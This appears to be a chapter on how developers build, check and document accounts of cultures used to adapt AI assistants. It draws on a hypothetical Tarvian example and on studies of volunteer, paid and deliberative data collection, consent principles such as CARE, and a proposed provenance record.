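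Suppose "Culture of Tarvia" contains this accurate sentence: "When an elderly parent falls ill, the eldest son usually makes the decisions." A hospital in the Tarvian capital then installs an assistant with a Tarvian adapter to send messages about treatment. Of every 1,000 families, 700 want the eldest son to decide, and 300 want the hospital to deal directly with the patient.

| What the assistant does | Families treated wrongly, per 1,000 |
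|---|---|
| Always writes to the eldest son | 300 |
| Writes to the son 70% of the time, at random | 0.7 × 300 + 0.3 × 700 = 420 |
| Asks the patient first | Close to 0 |

The assistant in the first row has turned "usually" into "always". Copying the true proportions, as in the second row, makes things worse, because the assistant then also fails some of the families who follow the custom. So if a developer trains the assistant to guess right as often as possible, it will learn to write to the son every time. Its mistakes will fall on the same 300 patients, many of whom may have been arguing with their sons about this for years. The sensible solution is to ask, and the sentence about Tarvian culture is still useful because the hospital can learn from it that it needs to ask.

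American life insurers once turned a description into a rule. In the 1880s, they charged Black customers the same premiums as white customers for two thirds of the benefit, as Chasalow and Levy recount from the work of the historian Dan Bouk. The insurers defended this with census figures that showed higher death rates among Black Americans, which is unsurprising so soon after slavery, and argued that the difference was permanent. Bouk calls this "fatalizing" because the companies treated figures about the past as settling people's future.

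Black activists and their allies won laws against the practice in several northern states from 1884. They argued that death rates could change now that slavery had ended, and that equal treatment was a right whether or not they did. A Tarvian patient can make both arguments. Customs about sons may already be weakening, and even if they aren't, other families' habits are a poor reason to discuss her illness with someone else.

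If hospitals throughout Tarvia write to eldest sons, more sons will make the decisions, and the next survey may find that they decide in 750 families out of 1,000 instead of 700. The account will have become more accurate by changing the people it describes, and more of them may recognise themselves in it. Some theorists of representation expect this, because they think representatives help to form the preferences they claim to report. One of them, Lisa Disch, suggests examining the conditions under which people came to their views, including who gets to make claims about them and what opportunity they have to respond. To respond, the patient in the hospital would first need to know that the assistant had made an assumption about her.

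## Commissioning and documenting accounts of a culture

A developer whose accounts of a culture do badly on these five tests can add text in the local language, recruit members of the culture to write or correct the text, let them choose the questions, or keep several accounts and record whose account each one is. Most projects combine some of these methods. Every method still leaves some people out, so the developer also needs permission from those who take part and a record of who they were.

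### Adding text in the local language

This repair takes the least work because the text already exists. Once native speakers have confirmed that the Tarvian edition's article isn't a translation, a developer could add it to the English one in an afternoon.

Sahu and colleagues found that each added language widened the range of places a dataset mentioned, but the share of cultural content levelled off. That share depended more on how people had chosen the material than on the number of languages.

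Adding a Wikipedia edition also doesn't separate peoples who share a language. Brazilians and Portuguese write the same Portuguese Wikipedia, so a developer who wants an account of Brazil has to pick the article on Brazil and check who wrote it. In India, most languages have no edition to add. The constitution recognises 22 languages, and *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 19,000 other minor languages, dialects and creoles, most of them without a Wikipedia edition. Madva and colleagues also say that most language models train on translations of English datasets, collected mainly in cities. Translating more of these datasets into Hindi would add nothing from an Indian village.

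### Recruiting members to write and correct

Aya, organised by the research arm of the Canadian company Cohere, is one of the largest volunteer efforts. Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) report in *Aya Dataset* that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered. They wrote questions and answers in languages they spoke fluently, edited existing ones and rated each other's work. This produced 204,114 question-and-answer pairs in 65 languages. Volunteers earned points on a public leaderboard and some received gifts, but none received a wage. The organiser for Telugu, a language of southern India, deliberately included a form of poetry that children learn at school but chatbots have little information about. Some contributors wrote their entries with their grandparents.

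Contributors approved about 81% of the original Aya pairs they rated, compared with 50% of those from an older collection built from templates. The Aya pairs were their own community's work, but a gap that wide probably reflects a real difference in quality.

Aya's totals don't show how few people wrote the data for some languages. The median language had 15 contributors, and in 12 languages five people or fewer wrote everything. One person supplied all the Zulu data, and another all the Sindhi data. A developer who trained a Zulu adapter on Aya would be training it on one volunteer's idea of Zulu life.

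Aya's volunteers needed internet access and free time. More than two thirds were between 18 and 35, and about 68% were men. A group of 35 Burmese volunteers stopped contributing when civil war broke out. A contributor's quality score was the average of other speakers' ratings, so someone who described an unpopular way of living could lose points for it.

Volunteers also had no guarantee that a model would learn from the text they contributed. They added so much Wolof, a West African language, that the organisers included it in the dataset although it wasn't on the original list. The *Aya Model* (2024) then left Wolof out of training.

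Google researchers and a colleague at Columbia University combined automated collection with paid contributions to build SCALE, a repository of named things such as dishes, garments and festivals from 29 countries, in 20 languages (Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*). A program took items from Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then suggested up to 300 more for each topic in each country. In nine countries, local people also contributed examples of food, clothing and festivals, adding about 200 items per topic that the other methods had missed. The researchers paid everyone at rates that met local legal requirements, but they don't report the amounts.

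Local checkers saw only the 30% of Gemini's suggestions that were least popular in web searches, so errors may remain in the other 70%. Three people judged each item they were shown, and it stayed if at least one of them said it belonged to their culture. This rule keeps more customs that only a minority recognizes than a majority vote would, but it also lets in more mistakes. Suppose that one Tarvian in five knows a real regional custom, that only those who know it would accept it, and that each checker has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting an invented one. If the checkers judge independently, the rule keeps the real custom about 49% of the time and the invented one about 27% of the time, compared with about 10% and 3% under a majority vote.

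| Chance that the item stays | One yes is enough | Two of three must say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Real custom, known to 20% | 49% | 10% |
| Invented custom | 27% | 3% |

When only one checker says yes, asking that checker who keeps the custom and where would help more than either rule. The entry could then include the answer.

SCALE had no local contributors for the other 20 countries, which include Nigeria, Peru and Portugal. It also uses one language per country, such as Hindi for India, English for Nigeria and Canada, and Spanish for Peru. Its format leaves out manners almost entirely. Landmarks and historical events make up about 90% of the collection, and entries are names without explanations. A Tarvian could add her country's tea to the list of foods, but she couldn't record the refusal or her grandmother's reason for it.

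### Letting members choose the questions

People who answer set questions have no say in which questions they get. In *Culture Cartography*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2025) let members of a culture change the questions as well as answer them. They hired 19 Indonesians and 9 Nigerians through the freelancing site Upwork, at $20 an hour plus bonuses for what participants added. A language model proposes up to five questions on a topic and up to five answers to each, and the software highlights answers in which the model has little confidence. Participants can rewrite or delete any question or answer and add their own, and the next suggestions build on their changes.

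For example, a Muslim from Java who gets a question about Christmas gifts in Indonesia can change it to one about Javanese gifts at Eid al-Fitr. In the training video, the presenter takes a model-generated claim that Indonesians commonly refuse a gift once or twice before accepting it, and narrows it to Chinese Indonesians. This case is very similar to the Tarvian tea example.

The same 28 people also answered a fixed set of questions. Given 100 guesses per question, DeepSeek R1, a strong Chinese model, produced 92% of the Nigerians' answers to the fixed questions but only 82% of their answers to questions they chose themselves. For Indonesia, the figures were 91% and 85%. Letting members choose the questions therefore yielded more information that the model couldn't produce, although some of it may be obscure rather than important, since the bonuses rewarded novelty.

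Ziems and colleagues then trained a small Llama model on each kind of data. These are its scores, in percent, on two existing tests of cultural knowledge.

| Training data | BLEnD, Nigeria | BLEnD, Indonesia | CulturalBench, Nigeria | CulturalBench, Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 56.0 | 66.5 | 50.0 | 46.2 |
| Answers to fixed questions | 59.3 | 73.2 | 50.0 | 65.4 |
| Answers to members' own questions | 62.5 | 73.6 | 63.6 | 65.4 |

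The study's headline gain of 19.2 points, from 46.2 to 65.4 in the last column, comes from a test with only 26 questions. The model went from 12 right answers to 17, and the data from fixed questions produced the same score. BLEnD is much more informative because it has over 16,000 questions for each country. On BLEnD, letting members choose the questions added 3.2 points for Nigeria and 0.4 for Indonesia compared with fixed questions, even though it used about half as many written answers. A second model, Qwen 2, gained little from either kind of data. Text from members clearly helped one model, but the extra benefit from letting them choose the questions is smaller and less certain.

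The Nigerian group was also less diverse than its list of ethnolinguistic groups suggests. Ziems and colleagues count seven such groups among the nine Nigerians, but three (Egba, Ijebu and Remo) are branches of the Yoruba, and a fourth is listed simply as Yoruba. In total, six of the nine people were Yoruba. None was Hausa, although the Hausa are one of the country's largest peoples. All participants needed to know English and have a good record on Upwork. They were also told in a training video to provide questions that distinguish a culture from others, which gave them a reason to leave out whatever they share with their neighbours, much as the Cultural Atlas does.

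For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a site for paid research, and paid them £9 an hour. Most held six conversations with language models on topics they chose: two on any subject, two on something that mattered to them and two on something controversial where they lived. They saw up to four models' answers to their opening message and scored each one.

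Kirk and colleagues used the scores to test what happens when a small group picks one model for everybody. When 100 white Americans chose, average satisfaction across the whole US sample tended to be slightly higher than when a representative 100 did, but people who weren't white were worse off. A developer who checked only the average would have preferred the white panel. The participants all spoke English and, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge, were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

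People who choose the topic have limited influence if models write all the answers. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that she is struggling with a loss, and it offers her four replies to choose from. She may want one that draws on her faith, but if all four are secular, her choice won't reveal this. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that models often fail to offer such variety. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases, averaged across 21 models. Asking for four answers representing diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

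The Community Alignment dataset, collected with that method, contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Its participants choose from a better set of responses than PRISM's did, but a model still writes them. A Brazilian Pentecostal, for example, chooses among a model's approximations of what a religious person might want to hear. The dataset leaves out people in other countries, and balancing for ethnicity doesn't ensure that it includes religious minorities or villagers.

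Group discussion gives people more room to object to the choices themselves. In STELA, a 2024 project, researchers at Google DeepMind asked members of four historically underrepresented groups in the United States to discuss what language models should and shouldn't say, using examples of model output. The researchers then drew norms from the discussions. Unlike someone moving a slider, participants could explain themselves and respond to each other.

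STELA included nobody outside the United States, and small discussions can't show how common a view is. People can also feel unable to speak openly in a group. A Tarvian daughter-in-law who hates pouring the tea may not admit it in front of her mother-in-law, so an organiser should hold separate sessions for people who depend on one another. Organisers could then use what they hear to write questions for a larger survey of how many people hold each view.

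### Keeping several accounts with their sources

A developer can also keep the conflicting accounts instead of choosing one. The Tarvian data might contain three entries on tea:

- "Women over 60 in the north: refuse the first glass, in case the host is short."
- "Students in the capital: accept at once. Refusing seems old-fashioned."
- "Foreign business handbook: always refuse the first glass."

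If the handbook turns out to be wrong, the developer can remove that entry without changing the others. A model trained on the labelled entries could tell a visitor to refuse at an older person's house but not to worry about refusing among students.

PRISM and Community Alignment preserve some of the material for this. Kirk and colleagues linked every PRISM score to an anonymous profile of the person who gave it. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, and participants explained 44% of their choices in their own words. Such explanations might preserve a reason like the grandmother's.

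Attribution has drawbacks. It makes the data harder to use, and the work is wasted if someone averages the entries before training. Three entries side by side can also look equally well supported when one has the support of 200 people and another only that of its author, so each label needs to include the number of supporters. Labels can also identify people. Any neighbour could recognise a woman labelled "Widowed weaver, 64, from a village of 300". An age band and a region would usually be specific enough to be useful.

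### Consent and the right to refuse

Permission to use an account of a culture for one purpose doesn't cover others, so a developer has to ask specifically about training. Projects that recruit people can ask them directly, and Kirk et al., Ziems et al. and Stepanyan et al. all obtained consent. Getting permission is harder when the text already exists. Wikipedia's editors accept a licence that lets others reuse their work, but the people an article describes haven't agreed to it.

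Individual consent is also not enough when knowledge belongs to a group. One member might happily describe a ceremony that the others consider private. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network that promotes Indigenous peoples' control of their data, published the CARE principles in 2019 to deal with such cases:

- Collective benefit: the people concerned should gain from the use of their data.
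- Authority to control: they decide how others may use it.
- Responsibility: whoever uses the data must be able to show how this supports them.
- Ethics: their rights and wellbeing come first at every stage.

The alliance meant CARE to complement the FAIR principles, under which researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The two can conflict, since publishing a recording of the ceremony would make it easy to reuse but end the group's control over it.

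Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has kept control of the speech data it collected. In 2018 it asked people to record themselves reading Māori phrases. About 2,500 people contributed more than 300 hours of speech in ten days, and Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recognition. It turned down outside companies that wanted the data because its leaders didn't want them to sell Māori their own language back as a service. It also wrote a licence, based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, that lets others use the data only in ways that benefit Māori.

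Te Hiku's refusal protected only the recordings it held. OpenAI trained Whisper, the speech recognition model it released in 2022, on over a thousand hours of Māori audio from other sources, and Te Hiku's staff objected that nobody had asked Māori people.

Te Hiku belongs to five local tribes, which gives it a good claim to decide on their behalf. Most countries have no such body. The CARE principles are for Indigenous peoples, whom states and researchers have often exploited. A Tarvian government that cited the principles to suppress gay Tarvians' accounts of their own lives would be acting against the principles' purpose.

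The right to refuse should include the right to withdraw a contribution later. This is easier with adapters, because a developer can delete the contribution and retrain a small adapter with fairly little computation, whereas removing it from a large model's pretraining would mean repeating most of that training. The developer can't recall copies of the adapter that other people have downloaded, and the consent form should explain this.

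Refusal also has a drawback, because if a northern minority declines to take part, the model still has whatever outsiders wrote about them. The developer should record the refusal and train the assistant to tell users that it has no reliable account of that group's customs, instead of guessing.

### What standard documentation leaves out

Data statements and datasheets are two widely known forms of documentation. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 to describe whose language a dataset contains. In a data statement, the dataset's makers explain why they chose the texts, which variety of a language the texts are in, who produced and labelled them, and for what audience. Datasheets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the same year, cover a dataset from its creation through its maintenance. The makers record who created and funded the dataset, how they collected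 and processed the data, whether people consented and can withdraw, which uses are unsuitable, and who will correct errors.

Both are good, but neither covers all five roles between a custom and a training example.

| Role | Data statement | Datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| Informant | Only if she also wrote the text | Only if the makers collected data from her directly |
| Author | Age, gender, ethnicity, native language and similar traits | How the makers obtained the text, but little about who wrote it |
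| Selector | Reasons for the choice, but not who made it | The team and its funder |
| Converter | Traits of people who wrote labelling guidelines | The processing steps, but not who carried them out |
| Checker | Traits of the people who labelled the data | Whether anyone labelled the data, but not how well they knew the culture |

The most serious omission is the informant. The makers of a dataset built from Wikipedia could name the editors as the authors without mentioning whose customs the editors had read about. Both forms also date from before language models wrote much training text, so they have no questions about which model wrote a story or what instructions it was given.

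Bender and Friedman ask people who build on older datasets to include those datasets' data statements. If NormAd had come with even a short data statement for the Cultural Atlas, anyone training on NormAd's scenarios would have seen the warning that the Atlas's profiles describe people relative to Australians.

### A one-page provenance record

The record below adds the missing roles. A developer fills in one record for each source and writes "unknown" for anything she can't find out, since a blank could also mean that nobody looked. The right-hand column is for the encyclopedic text in the Portuguese adapter by Adilazuarda and colleagues. That text describes Portugal, although the adapter is for Brazilians.

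| Field | What to enter | Portuguese adapter, encyclopedic text |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Title, language, amount, exact version and date | "Culture of Portugal", almost certainly from English Wikipedia; 186 sentences; version and date unknown |
| People described | Country, region, group and period | The Portuguese |
| People served | Whose values the model should follow | Brazilians |
| Informants | Whose experience the text rests on | Unknown; the article's references would give some idea |
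| Authors | Who wrote the text, and what share came from members of the culture | Wikipedia editors; share unknown until someone checks the page history |
| Intended readers | For whom they wrote | Readers of English anywhere |
| Selector | Who chose the text, and by what rule | The study's researchers, who wanted detail on norms, social practices and history; no reason given for Portugal |
| Converter | The person or program, with its template or instructions | The study's template, which has no field for author, date or region |
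| Checkers | Who they were and what they had to judge | None mentioned |
| Permission | Who agreed to what, and who refused | Wikipedia's licence allows reuse; no sign that anyone consulted Brazilians or Portuguese |
| Omissions and disputes | Who is missing, and what members disagree about | Brazilian life; disputes within Portugal not examined |
| Corrections | Who receives them, who must reply, and how they reach the model | Anyone can edit the article; no known route to the adapter |
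| Decision | Use, use with limits, or replace | Replace |

Filling in the second and third rows takes a minute and is enough to reveal the problem. The other rows matter when the developer looks for a replacement, because "Culture of Brazil" could have the right subject and still leave nearly every other field unknown.

The adapter's other sources need their own records. The survey answers should pass the first comparison, since the study names Brazil as the population. The developer can filter the NormAd scenarios by country label.

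She could then add what Brazilians contributed to SCALE about food, clothing and festivals, and the choices Brazilians made in Community Alignment. Aya's Portuguese data came from more than 80 people, but Singh and colleagues point out that European and Brazilian Portuguese differ in formality, grammar, spelling and vocabulary, so she would need to know where each contributor came from before using that data.

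None of these contains much about manners or family life, so she would have to commission that part. At the rate Ziems and colleagues paid, 40 Brazilians writing for ten hours each would cost $8,000 before bonuses, and ten others could spend five hours each checking the result for another $1,000. Freelance sites won't reach a fishing village in Amazonas or people who can't read, so some of the money should go to local interviewers who record what people say. If she wants an account of an Indigenous people's customs, she should ask them first and be prepared for them to say no.

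### Signs that a repair has failed

A company may bring in Tarvian reviewers mainly so that it can mention them. The best way to tell is to compare the draft they received with the final text. If they raised 60 objections and the company acted on only four, all about spelling, they had no real influence. Speed can also suggest a token review, since a reviewer who approved 600 stories in two hours spent 12 seconds on each. If reviewers approve nearly everything, they may have been careless or the text may have been good. To find out which, the company can insert 20 customs from neighbouring Norvia that Tarvians don't share and count how many the reviewers reject.

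Translated text can end up with a label like "written by native speakers". In Aya, for example, contributors could start from machine translations of English datasets, and an edited pair qualified for the final dataset once the changes totaled five characters. Singh and colleagues report that 7,757 pairs, under 4% of the total, came from edited translations, but a less careful project might not keep count. Readers can often spot such text by its content, such as when an example written for Tarvians explains where Tarvia is.

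Emigrants may also end up representing their whole country of birth, because they are often online, speak English and live near the researchers. PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries, but Kirk and colleagues recruited participants in only 35, counting the UK and the US, so many of the other 40 are probably represented mainly by people who had left. PRISM includes both country of birth and country of residence, so a developer can check this. Emigrants shouldn't be excluded, since some can say things that would be dangerous to say at home, but the data should identify them as emigrants and include the year they left if they are willing to give it.

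Finally, even a well-run project can stop maintaining its dataset. The contracts end, messages to the contact address go unanswered, and five years later the adapter's output may still include advice to refuse the first glass when hardly anyone does. Before relying on such a dataset, a developer can submit a correction she knows to be right, note how long a reply takes, and test the adapter on that point after its next update.
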